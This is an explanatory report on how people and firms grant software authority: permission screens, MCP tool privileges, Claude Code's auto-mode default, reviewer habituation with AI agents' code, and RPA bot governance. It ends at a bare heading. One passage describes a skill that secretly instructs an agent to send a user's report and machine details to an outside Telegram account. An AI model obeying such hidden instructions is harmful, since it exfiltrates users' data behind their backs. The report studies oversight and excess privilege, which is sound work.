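Many of the programs that plug into Google's office software only recently began letting users approve each permission separately. Google (2025) introduced this option in January 2025 for scripts that people run directly from the editor of Apps Script, its tool for automating documents and email. In May, Google (2025) gave developers of add-ons that run on outside servers until 1 December to support it. Published web apps followed, and in January 2026 Google (2026) extended the new consent screen to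 all chat apps built with Apps Script.

The new screen applies only to new grants, so an app that someone approved in full in 2023 keeps all the access it had. The May 2025 change also excluded add-ons that a company's administrator installs.

For example, if a script requests access to both spreadsheets and forms, the user can now allow only the spreadsheets (Google, 2025). But each checkbox covers a whole scope, so Uber's customer can still only allow or refuse "read all your email". According to Google's *How to handle granular permissions*, an app that requests a single scope and doesn't use Google for sign-in shows no checkbox.

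Another default is whether the boxes start ticked. CloudSponge, whose software imports address books, complained that Google left the boxes empty. CloudSponge's users went straight to the approve button without ticking any, so the software received empty address books. This is one vendor's anecdote, without numbers, but it fits the research on habituation, because people who click by habit will grant too little if the boxes start empty and too much if they start ticked.

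### Tools for AI agents

Agents increasingly connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A developer writes an MCP server, a program that provides tools for tasks such as searching a database or adding a calendar event. The user connects the server to the app that runs her agent, and the AI model then chooses which tools to use.

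Connecting an agent to a single server can give it many tools. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), GitHub's official server offered more than 90, including some that delete files. Most apps gave users no easy way to limit an agent to a safe subset of tools, and almost all of them switched on new tools automatically when a server added them. An agent could therefore gain tools that the server didn't offer when the user approved the connection.

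Permission prompts don't solve this, because they show users little about what the server behind a tool can reach. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *My Credentials, Please* that a server on the user's own computer typically has broad access to her files, whatever the prompt describes. Of the 4,806 servers they examined, 787 (16.4 percent) could access files although their main purpose was something else. This is only a rough screen, since a server that stores an agent's notes has a good reason to save files. In closer tests of selected servers, they confirmed 150 cases in which an attacker could make a tool exceed its proper limits.

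Several larger figures about MCP say less about excess privilege than they seem to:

- Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, found that 1,438 of 2,562 servers used network functions and 1,237 used system functions, such as starting other programs. That shows how powerful servers are, but a web search tool can't work without the network.
- Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found that about 41 percent of 7,973 servers on the internet required no login. The danger there is that strangers can use the server, and most of the open servers they looked at more closely were tests or demonstrations.
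- *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) reports that 46 percent of 6,137 servers had a flaw that let one caller's authorization serve for others.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring excess. It examines skills, which are packages of instructions and code that equip an agent for a particular job. The researchers generated tasks that users might give each skill, and counted an action as excessive if the task didn't authorize it or if the agent could complete the task without it. By this test, 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or about 10 percent, did more than the task required. One skill, which was supposed to chart a user's working hours, also told the agent to send the report and details of the user's computer to an outside account on Telegram, a messaging service, while the user would have seen only the chart.

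These counts show that excess access often comes from developers, at a point where users can hardly detect it. But they all give an unused program the same weight as a popular one, so they don't measure what share of users are exposed.

Developers also decide whether users see prompts at all. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, used an AI model to classify the code of 1,723 apps that connect to MCP servers, and checked a sample by hand. Only 37 percent could stop and ask the user before running a tool. Many of the others let users switch servers or tools on and off in advance, but 20 percent of all the apps had neither control. The chat app NextChat passed the model's requests straight to the tools and kept a record, while ChatMCP showed a box that the user had to answer first. Two equally cautious people could therefore supervise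 their agents very differently because they downloaded different apps.

Most of these apps are probably small, and the best-known agents do have prompts. But the study suggests that some of the differences between people in the survey of 203 developers may be differences between the products they use. In that survey, knowing who the developer was predicted an agent's autonomy much better than knowing the activity.

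### The change of default in Claude Code

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user about each action that no rule covered. From 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode, which relies on the automated reviewer instead. Some users who had set a different default were asked once whether to switch, and anyone who had pinned a default kept it. Large organizations on Enterprise plans still had to turn the mode on, though Anthropic planned to change this too. In October, it announced the same default for most of its other apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

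By changing the default, a company changed how much its agent could do without asking, for every user who had never touched the setting. This overrode their wishes only if they would have picked something different.

Most users had at some point switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again", so many were clearly not content with the old default. That is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the fourth view, in which people simply keep the settings they are given. But it doesn't show that they wanted auto mode, because clicking "don't ask again" for one command is a much smaller step than letting a reviewer decide about nearly all of them. The rest had done neither, perhaps because they valued the prompts or had never thought about it.

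For some users, auto mode is the stricter setting. It ignores rules broad enough to allow any Python program, so commands that ran unchecked in July needed the reviewer's approval once those users switched. The new default therefore gave some agents less authority and others more.

It would help to know how many people had chosen auto mode while it was optional, and how many switched back after August. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the first number and came too early for the second. Both would still be hard to interpret, because Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the reviewer's extra computing when it changed the default, which also made auto mode more attractive. Employers can set the default too. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, so their settings are weak evidence of what they prefer.

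A randomized experiment could separate preference from inertia. Anthropic could start half of its new users with prompts and half in auto mode, show both groups how to switch, and check their settings a month later. Suppose 80 percent of the first group still had prompts and 85 percent of the second were still in auto mode. Auto mode would then be in use by 20 percent of one group and 85 percent of the other, and only the starting point could explain the gap of 65 percentage points. In general,

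share who follow the default = share who keep prompts + share who keep auto mode − 1

provided that nobody rejects a setting just because it is the default. With these invented numbers, 20 percent of users would choose auto mode wherever they started, 15 percent would choose prompts, and the company would decide for the remaining 65 percent. A result near zero would mean that users make up their own minds.

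## Whether experience improves judgement or only reduces checking

People tend to give an agent more freedom the longer they use it. The extra freedom reflects earned trust if they have learned where the agent fails and stopped checking the rest, but it is neglect if they have only got used to the agent, even if they feel confident.

Users should approve more of an agent's actions with experience whether they are learning to judge its work or only getting used to it, so a rising approval rate doesn't favour either explanation. The share of the agent's mistakes that users miss should rise if they are only getting used to it, but not if they are learning. Users who have learned might interrupt the agent more or less often than before, but mostly when it has gone wrong, whereas habituated users should interrupt less.

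There is also a third possibility, that the agent has improved and the user hasn't changed at all. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 code changes from an agent, and later another 100. The numbers are invented:

| | Good changes approved | Bad changes approved | Approval rate | Bad changes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 42 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 50% | 80% |
| Later, if she has learned | 56 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 60% | 90% |
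| Later, if she has got used to the agent | 45 of 60 | 15 of 40 | 60% | 63% |
| Later, if only the agent has improved | 56 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 60% | 80% |

Her approval rate rises by the same amount in all three cases, so a researcher has to know which changes were bad to tell them apart. Most studies of real use lack that information.

### Auto-approve and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20 percent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 used it in over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from the user's message until Claude stops working.

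Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise as they gain experience. A beginner who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, whereas an experienced user lets Claude run and steps in when something goes wrong. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 57 percent said they worked this way, watching the agent's output and intervening when needed. Experienced users also interrupt more often, which suggests that they have not simply stopped paying attention.

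But interruptions per turn can rise without users becoming more vigilant, because longer turns contain more actions to interrupt. A user who stops one action in 100 will interrupt about 5 percent of turns that contain five actions and about 9 percent of turns that contain nine. Interruptions per action would settle whether vigilance rose, but Anthropic doesn't report them.

Users often interrupt an agent for reasons that have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

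The experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who used Claude Code that heavily may have liked auto-approve from their first week. Following the same users over time would show how much each of them changed. Some of the increase may also come from people discovering the setting, since Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time.

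The study shows that experienced users approve less and interrupt more, but it doesn't show whether they interrupt at the right moments or how many mistakes they miss.

*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of coding-agent sessions that developers chose to publish on GitHub, gives some reason for doubt. In its Claude Code sessions, users interrupted between 3.5 and 5.2 percent of turns, and after about 46 percent of prompts they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. But when the agent had written more than 99 percent of the code, a security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people had written all of it. Users pushed back about as often in both kinds of session. The projects may have differed, but frequent objections didn't remove the flaws.

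### Whether people allow less autonomy than agents can handle

Anthropic also argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people allow them. Part of its evidence is that the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Because the increase was smooth and didn't jump whenever a new model came out, Anthropic concludes that better models can't be the whole explanation, and that growing trust and more ambitious tasks probably contributed.

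That is reasonable, although users moving gradually to new models would also produce a smooth rise. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds throughout. This probably reflects how much work people had to hand over at one time, since an agent that finishes a job in 45 seconds didn't need more autonomy.

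Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The estimate measures how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs, and Anthropic acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable. Whether an agent can handle more autonomy also depends on how much damage it does when it fails.

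The figures from Anthropic's staff are more persuasive because they include an outcome. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the models also improved over those months, so employees may have had less to correct.

Anthropic treats more interruptions by customers as a sign of active supervision, and fewer interventions by employees as a sign that Claude deserved more freedom. Both readings could be right, but if a rise and a fall can both be taken to support looser control, the number of interruptions can't be used to test whether looser control is justified.

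### Knowing the task and knowing the agent

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study by Anthropic, has better data on who succeeds with an agent. Claude read about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people and rated each user's expertise in the task at hand. The agent took about five actions per prompt from a novice and about 12 per prompt from an expert. Novices reached verified success, which requires evidence such as passing tests, in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts reached verified success 15 percent of the time and novices 4 percent.

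The people who let the agent do more per instruction also got better results, as the earned-trust account predicts. But the difference in actions is much smaller after adjusting for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model. With those adjustments, Anthropic found 9 percent more actions for each step up its five-point scale from novice to expert, or about 40 percent more for an expert than for a novice. Without them, experts had more than twice as many.

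Expertise here means knowledge of the subject, not long use of the agent. A senior engineer asking her first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. Someone in her 750th session could still be a novice at what she is asking for, and so be badly placed to notice mistakes. The ratings are also partly circular, because Claude considered whether the user tended to correct it or it tended to correct the user. A user may therefore look more expert because her session went well.

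### Four hundred reviewers of agents' code

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 GitHub reviewers over about seven months of 2025. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents. The reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews in that time, each of which could approve the change, request revisions or just comment.

| | First tenth of each person's reviews | Last tenth |
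|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested revisions | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points, and comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. The rise in approval was smaller, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, between the first and second halves of each person's reviews. Fifty-two percent of reviewers became more approving, while 28 percent became less approving.

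Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains why reviewers approved more over time. They argue that reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as deeply, whereas these reviewers commented less. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the number of comments doesn't measure how closely reviewers inspect a change. A reviewer who reads a good change closely may have nothing to say about it. If approvals rise for any reason, including better code, comments will probably fall.

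The data on review time are also unclear. The median delay between opening a pull request and reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that delay could be waiting time. Yu and colleagues suggest that changes spent longer in the queue and less time under active review, but the study did not measure how long reviewers spent actively reading.

Workload could also produce this pattern without any change in trust or habit. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company with 802 developers that had set out to double its output with AI. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. These reviewers seem to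 have spread a fixed amount of attention over more work. If so, they need fewer changes to review, and warning them against complacency won't help much.

### Whether the agents had improved

If the agents' code got better during 2025, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure the code's quality, but several of their comparisons are relevant to the question.

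The most striking comparison is with code written by people in the same repositories. Approval of agents' changes rose from 30.7 percent in January to 41.7 percent in July, while approval of human changes fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June. This rules out reviewers having become more lenient about everything, but the agents may have improved, which would produce the same pattern. Developers may also have started giving agents easier work and keeping the harder changes for themselves, which would raise the agents' approval rate and lower the human one even if reviewers' standards stayed the same. The typical size of agents' changes stayed flat, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation because size is a crude guide to difficulty.

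Yu and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer's experience or the calendar date better predicted approval, since the date should matter if agents were improving. Experience did better, with a positive effect for 65 percent of reviewers, compared with 46 percent for the date. But each reviewer's experience grows over time, and half the reviewers had written 17 reviews or fewer, so the two effects are hard to separate.

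Two other studies examined whether projects accepted more of the agents' work over time. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests from the same dataset and found that only Devin's acceptance rate rose steadily, by 0.77 percentage points a week. The rates for the other agents, including GitHub Copilot, were largely stable. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) analysed 9,227 agent pull requests and found no significant trend in the share that projects accepted.

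Reviewers' approval rose most for Copilot, by 9.1 points, which seems to count against improvement. However, acceptance depends on the same human decisions, so it can't show independently whether the code improved. And if Copilot's reviewers had become careless, its acceptance rate should have risen too.

One possible explanation is that reviewers went through fewer rounds. Pinna and colleagues found that Copilot pull requests received almost five reviews each on average. A quarter of a reviewer's reviews are approvals if she comments three times before approving a change, but half are if she comments only once before approving the same change. Fewer rounds could mean cleaner code or less thorough reviewing.

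Better evidence would come from what happened to the code afterwards. At the company that doubled its output, He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, even though people were checking less. Automated review had grown from about 19 to 84 percent of pull requests, which may have made up for some of the lost scrutiny, and many defects never lead to a reversal. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked accepted code in 182 repositories and found that agents' contributions needed more corrective work than human ones. For every 10-point increase in the share of changes that a project accepted without review, the maintenance burden of its agents' code was about 6 percent higher. Projects that skip reviews may be careless in other ways, but the result suggests that reviews still catch some problems.

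There is fairly good evidence that people check agents' code less as they gain experience. The evidence that their judgement gets worse is much weaker, because none of these studies of working reviewers measured what share of bad changes the reviewers caught.

### How people revise their beliefs about an AI

Researchers can measure learning directly in experiments because they control how often the AI is right. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated AI on ten questions in each of three tasks. The AI was right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel planning and 90 percent on questions about pictures. Participants either answered each question themselves or let the AI answer it. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one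 right.

The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. After each answer, the belief should move by

(result − current belief) ÷ (n + t)

where the result is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n is how many earlier observations the person's starting belief is worth. Suppose someone starts at 60 percent, with a belief worth nine observations, and the AI gets the first question wrong. Her belief should move by (0 − 0.6) ÷ 10, or down six points to 54 percent.

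To calculate n, the researchers asked participants to forecast how they would revise their belief after one right or one wrong answer. People moved in the right direction but only about half as far as these forecasts implied, which in this example would leave her at about 57 percent. Many of the forecasts were inconsistent, and the main analysis covers fewer than half of the trials. Less strict rules for including trials gave nearly the same result.

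Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Participants who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next with one three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a mistake because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since an AI that does well at one thing often does well at others, and participants could not have known that this one had been set up differently. Carryover is still a real danger with an agent that writes excellent summaries but is poor at judging which files are safe to delete.

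Delegation followed these beliefs. The researchers estimated that a belief 10 points higher raised the odds of delegating by about 21 percent, and that self-confidence 10 points higher lowered them by about 14 percent. People who revise their beliefs slowly will therefore be slow to give a good agent more authority, and slow to take it back if an update makes the agent worse. The gradual rise in auto-approve among Claude Code users is consistent with slow learning, but also with habituation.

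People can also learn to spot an AI's individual mistakes. In an experiment in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI's answers were right, using only the confidence it reported. Over 50 rounds, the group with a sensibly calibrated AI went from accepting 48 percent of its wrong answers to 18 percent, and from accepting 72 percent of its right answers to 90 percent. Half of the answers were wrong, so the group's overall approval rate fell from about 60 to 54 percent while its judgement improved a great deal. In another group, high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, and 44 percent of people failed to learn this.

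Participants in both experiments saw the correct answer every time, and the AI made many mistakes. Users of real agents get similar feedback on some things, such as whether a program runs, but very little on rare disasters. If one session in 1,000 ended in serious damage, nearly half of the people who had completed 750 sessions would never have seen any. They would have learned a lot about how well the agent writes code but almost nothing about whether they could safely stop checking its commands.

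### What would separate learning from habituation

The most useful data would come from planting known errors in people's ordinary work, at random points over several months, and stopping the harmful ones before they ran. Researchers would record what share of the errors each person caught and how many harmless actions they blocked. Someone who was learning would catch at least as many errors as before while blocking fewer harmless actions, whereas someone who was habituating would catch fewer errors. The three-week experiment in which students accepted more and more forbidden app permissions came close to this design and found habituation, but the students had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Anthropic's experiment with professional testers planted only one dangerous command per person, so it could not show whether anyone changed over time.

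To test whether agents have improved, researchers could give experienced reviewers a mix of new and year-old code changes with the dates removed. If the reviewers approve more of the old changes than reviewers did at the time, either their standards have fallen or they have learned to recognize sound code. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by checking which of the old changes later caused trouble.

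Companies that run agents could use their existing logs to check whether the agent had gone wrong before each interruption, and whether the user had a chance to stop each serious mistake. Measuring interruptions per action would also be more informative than measuring them per turn.

Researchers could plant errors in an agent's work, then show half of the users the errors they missed and tell the other half nothing. If only the first group kept catching errors, that would suggest experience can teach people to supervise agents well if someone tells them what they missed.

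## How firms gave authority to rule-following bots

Companies have had longer than most individual users to learn from delegating to software. Since the early 2010s, many have used robotic process automation (RPA), in which software bots carry out fixed, rule-based office tasks through existing programs. In a 2017 worldwide survey by the consultancy Deloitte (*The Robots are ready. Are you?*), 53 percent of respondents had started using RPA, though people who answer a survey about robots are probably keener on them than average. Public bodies adopted RPA too. US federal agencies had about 1,000 automations running in 2021, according to the Federal RPA Community of Practice's *State of Federal RPA Report* (2021).

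Organizations have some advantages over a lone user facing a permission prompt. They can give the decision to specialists, write policies and send in auditors. The record of robotic process automation (RPA) shows how they used these advantages with simple, scripted software.

### Bots that work through the screen

To build a bot, someone breaks a task into small steps, such as opening a program, copying a number from one field and typing it into another. The bot then repeats the steps. Where the task branches, it follows if-then rules, and it leaves cases that the rules don't cover to a person. Employees can often lay out the steps visually, without much programming knowledge, as Schlegel, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) explain in *How to conduct successful business process automation projects?*

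Because the bot uses the same screens as the staff, the firm doesn't have to alter its underlying systems. But bots break easily. For *A typology of challenges in the context of robotic process automation implementation*, Kraus, Fißler and Schlegel (2024) interviewed six consultants who had worked on several RPA projects, and heard that even a minor change to a website can stop a bot from working properly.

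A bot that works through the screen signs in like an employee, so it can access whatever its account can, whereas an app that connects through OAuth has to request particular scopes.

An attended bot uses the credentials of the employee who is logged on while it runs. Protiviti (2022), a consultancy, points out that the employee may have permission to send emails outside the company or even to use its bank account, and the bot then has those permissions too. An unattended bot runs on a schedule with nobody logged on, so the firm has to supply an account, which may belong to the bot or to an employee.

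A firm that gives a bot its own account can tell from the records whether the bot or a person did something, and can shut the bot out without locking out an employee. But the account can still give the bot more access than it needs, because whoever sets it up may copy the permissions of the person who used to do the job.

### What an invoice bot needs and what it gets

Strategic Finance's *Govern your bots!* describes invoice processing as a common use for unattended bots. Suppose a company has a bot enter suppliers' invoices into its accounting system every night, using the account of the clerk who used to do this. The details below are invented, but the clerk's permissions are ordinary for the job.

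| Step | Access the bot needs | What the clerk's account adds |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the invoices | Read one shared mailbox | Read the clerk's own mail and write to anyone |
| Check each invoice against an order | Read orders and supplier records | Change a supplier's bank details |
| Enter the invoice | Create draft entries | Edit or delete earlier entries |
| Report problems | Add to one list | Open every shared finance folder |
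| Pay the supplier | None, because a manager releases payments | View the company's bank account and prepare transfers |

If everything goes as planned, the bot never uses the extra authority in the last column, because no step in its script requires it. That authority matters if someone steals the password, alters the script or makes a mistake in it. An intruder who gained access to the bot's account could change a supplier's bank details and wait for the manager to release the next payment.

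To narrow the access, someone has to list every screen the bot will open, and the accounting system has to offer a role that fits. If the only roles are "clerk" and "manager", the company has much the same problem as the Uber customer who can't share only her flight confirmations.

### Choosing the tasks

Firms were much more deliberate about which tasks to automate. *Get ready for robots* (2016), by EY, an accounting and consulting firm that sells RPA services, advised clients to begin with tasks of low or medium complexity that would each save at least half of a full-time job. It recommended that they first aim to automate the lowest-value 70 percent of a process and leave the most valuable 30 percent to people. Complex or critical processes could wait until the client had more experience.

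Firms usually did this for economic reasons. Automating a task saves half a job only if the task comes up often. The task also has to follow fixed rules, because a bot without AI can't exercise judgement and has to pass every exception to an employee. Schlegel and colleagues note that a process with many exceptions becomes slower and more complicated, because people and bots keep handing work back and forth.

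These criteria also reduce risk, even when nobody is thinking about risk. A bot that follows clear rules on standard data is less likely to go wrong, and people can test it on old cases first. But the criteria only cover how predictable a task is, so a task can meet them even if a mistake would do a lot of damage. For example, changing a supplier's bank details is a short task with fixed rules, but it is among the most dangerous things an accounts department does.

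### Who made the decision

*Organizing Robotic Process Automation*, a study of three firms, reports that local business units usually acquire and set up RPA outside the IT department's control. EY recommended a similar arrangement, in which a team owned by the business runs the bots and IT provides support and shares in their governance. Its reason was that IT doesn't manage the human workforce either.

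*Governing Robotic Process Automation in the Public Sector* (Güner, Han and Juell-Skielse, 2026) describes how a Turkish municipality and two Swedish universities controlled their use of bots, based on 16 interviews. In the municipality, which had about 12,000 employees, the IT department ran the programme and its head had to approve every automation. The municipality automated eight processes. At one of the universities, anyone could have a bot during the pilot project if they built it themselves. That university later decided to create a central team in its finance department. The other university, where finance had led from the start, already had such a team and automated 25 processes with a staff of only 700.

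The municipality's bots worked with outside government websites, whereas the universities' bots stayed within the universities' own systems. The municipality had riskier connections and tighter control, as we would expect if firms match authority to risk. However, Güner and colleagues also link its approach to Turkey's centralized public administration, and two cases aren't enough to separate these explanations. The Swedish pilot suggests a less careful process, in which staff build bots before the organization works out who is responsible for them.

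### Why staff accepted bots or resisted them

*Old Ways or New Bots* tests whether status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for the current way of doing things, holds RPA back. The 2025 study began with an online experiment with 150 people affiliated with nonprofit organizations. The researchers randomly assigned them to read general information about RPA, a success story, both or neither, and then asked what they thought of it.

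The general information had no significant effect on any of the four attitudes the researchers hoped to change. The success story slightly raised people's view of the benefits but didn't affect the other three. That is one significant result out of eight, and eight independent tests at the usual threshold would produce at least one by chance about a third of the time.

People who saw larger benefits, and those who felt more able to handle the change, expected bots to be more useful and easier to use. These expectations went with a stronger intention to use bots. Fear of loss made no significant difference. But the researchers randomized only the texts, so the links between attitudes are correlations, and no participant had to hand any work to a bot.

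The researchers then interviewed 11 people in and around a municipal energy supplier that had built 14 bots, and found that the effort of switching to RPA mattered a lot. They had left it out of the experiment because they expected it not to matter. One employee described meeting for weeks and discovering each time that the group had forgotten another step of the task. Her department's initiative ended without a working bot, while the sales department had several. The consultants Kraus and colleagues interviewed also said that firms rarely have written descriptions of their processes, and that employees often don't fully understand what they do.

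A firm that can't list the steps of a task has a security problem as well as an adoption problem. It doesn't know what access the task requires, so it will find it much easier to give the bot an employee's account.

Some of the supplier's staff resisted. An outside trainer said that some employees feared their easy, repetitive work would be replaced with harder work. Others were certain that their own jobs could not be automated. These interviews come from one organization with an older workforce, where one interviewee thought automation would mostly help colleagues retire early.

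*Implementation of Robotic Process Automation in U. S. Federal Government* (2025) is based on interviews with 12 people involved in RPA at nine agencies. The most common barriers related to cyber security, including the policies and the process of complying with them. This is evidence that agencies examined bots before letting them run, but it doesn't show that they narrowed the bots' access as a result. People whose job is to launch bots may also see even a sensible check as an obstacle.

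### The claim that 30 to 50 percent of projects fail

Articles about RPA often report that 30 to 50 percent of projects fail. The figure appears in EY's 2016 paper, where the firm says it had seen "as many as 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail". EY doesn't say how many projects it had in mind, how it chose them or what counted as failure.

The claim became firmer as people repeated it. EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019) presents it as the finding of "an EY study". Schlegel and colleagues, citing a 2019 book, apply the range to all RPA projects, not just initial ones. Kraus and colleagues, citing other academic work, write that around 50 percent fail. These later versions may not all come from EY's remark, but none includes a count of projects.

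EY also could not estimate the failure rate reliably, because clients often hired it after a first attempt had failed. Suppose 10 of 100 firms fail at their first project, and a consultancy works with 5 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90. Of its 14 clients, 36 percent will have failed, compared with 10 percent of all firms. The true rate could be within EY's range or well below it.

Deloitte's survey results are much more positive. Deloitte reports that RPA paid for itself in less than 12 months, and that 86 percent of respondents said it had met or exceeded their productivity expectations. But Deloitte sells consulting too, and firms that had abandoned RPA had less reason to answer, so the real failure rate remains unknown.

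Even a reliable failure rate would reveal little about whether firms gave bots too much authority. It would include projects that never got past the pilot, which do little harm, but a bot that saved money while using a finance manager's password would count as a success. EY's ten common problems include poor planning, unsuitable tasks and slow delivery, but not excessive access. EY advises firms to involve security staff early so that they don't delay the launch.

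### Bots without owners

Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues (2024) looked more directly at control in *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation (RPA)*. They interviewed professionals about the drawbacks of RPA in accounting and identified serious security problems, complicated governance and costs that firms underestimate. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, staff can put bots to work without adequate oversight because they are easy to build. Güner and colleagues cite related work by Eulerich and others on weak access controls and unclear responsibilities, especially where bots work across several systems.

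Waddoups told Hurst (2023), in *Q&A*, that one company got into trouble with its external auditors because it didn't know how many bots it had. A company without that count can't know what its bots have access to. Waddoups added that almost none of the companies in a separate survey had any framework for developing and managing bots.

Eulerich and colleagues also found that employees can forget how to do a task once a bot has taken it over, which makes them less able to notice when the bot goes wrong or to step in when it stops. Because the researchers asked specifically about drawbacks, their interviews don't show how common such problems are.

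Borghoff and Plattfaut (2022), in *Steering the Robots*, are the source that Güner and colleagues cite for the problem of adoption outrunning control. They identify six factors that influence how firms govern bots:

- whether the business or IT leads
- how experienced the departments are
- how complex the systems are
- how much the departments differ
- whether the firm puts security or innovation first
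- whether the programme is local or global

Complex systems and a focus on security favour central control. This is one way to match control to risk, but it applies to the whole firm or department. None of the six factors is the harm a particular bot could do.

### An audit of 119 bots

The most detailed evidence comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), the US agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing. It should have been a strong performer, since it had set up the government's network for sharing advice on RPA and had a written security policy for bots. By December 2022 it had 119 active bots and had retired another 24. Its inspector general, an independent watchdog within the agency, compared the policies with what staff did. GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) reports large gaps:

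| What GSA's policies required | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Monitoring that raises an alert if a bot handles more data than it should | The programme never developed it |
| Weekly checks of the activity logs by the employees who run the bots | These employees never had access to the logs |
| A yearly review of each bot's security and activities | The programme did not complete these reviews |
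| A description, in each system's security plan, of how bots use that system | None of the 16 plans met the requirement, and seven didn't mention bots |
| Notice to account managers within 14 days when someone no longer needs access | After bots retired, 55 of the 56 employees who had run them kept their access for longer than 14 days |

In one case, seven employees kept access for almost ten months to a retired bot that had handled social security numbers. GSA never removed access for the 13 developers who had built the retired bots. The programme's director said nobody setting up the programme had thought about how to retire a bot. Individuals make the same mistake when they leave old apps connected to their Google accounts, but GSA had a policy and security staff to prevent it.

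Staff told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic. In February 2023, during the audit, GSA removed all three kinds of monitoring from its policy. It also downgraded the rule on security plans, in place since November 2019, to a suggestion. Dropping an unworkable rule can be sensible, but the auditors found that GSA had made these changes in response to their questions, without fully assessing what the bots needed.

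GSA accepted all seven recommendations but disputed parts of the finding. It pointed out that the 14-day limit applied to notifying account managers, not to removing access, and said it disabled retired bots promptly. It also said its controls made it technically impossible for a bot to delete thousands of records by mistake before anyone noticed. The auditors replied that they had described this as a general risk of RPA, not as something they had found at GSA. They reported no leaks or damage caused by a bot.

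The auditors chose the 16 security plans by hand-picking 20 bots, so the results don't strictly apply to all 21 systems that bots used, though the plans cover most of those systems. GSA agreed to restore the rule on security plans. An undated page from the GSA Office of Inspector General lists four of the seven recommendations as still open.

GSA also didn't know how much it was gaining from the bots. In an earlier audit, the inspector general found that GSA had claimed the bots saved more than 240,000 working hours a year without checking with the people who used them, and that it hadn't tracked what the bots cost.

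GSA may not be typical, but the tax inspector general found that the Internal Revenue Service had also not established an effective governance structure for its bots, according to an audit report published by Tax Notes. Private firms rarely publish such audits, so nobody can say whether they do better. Some do have controls. For *RPA in Accounting Risk and Internal Control*, Kogan, Kokina and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 managers of RPA programmes about the controls they had adopted.

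### Simple tasks and broad access

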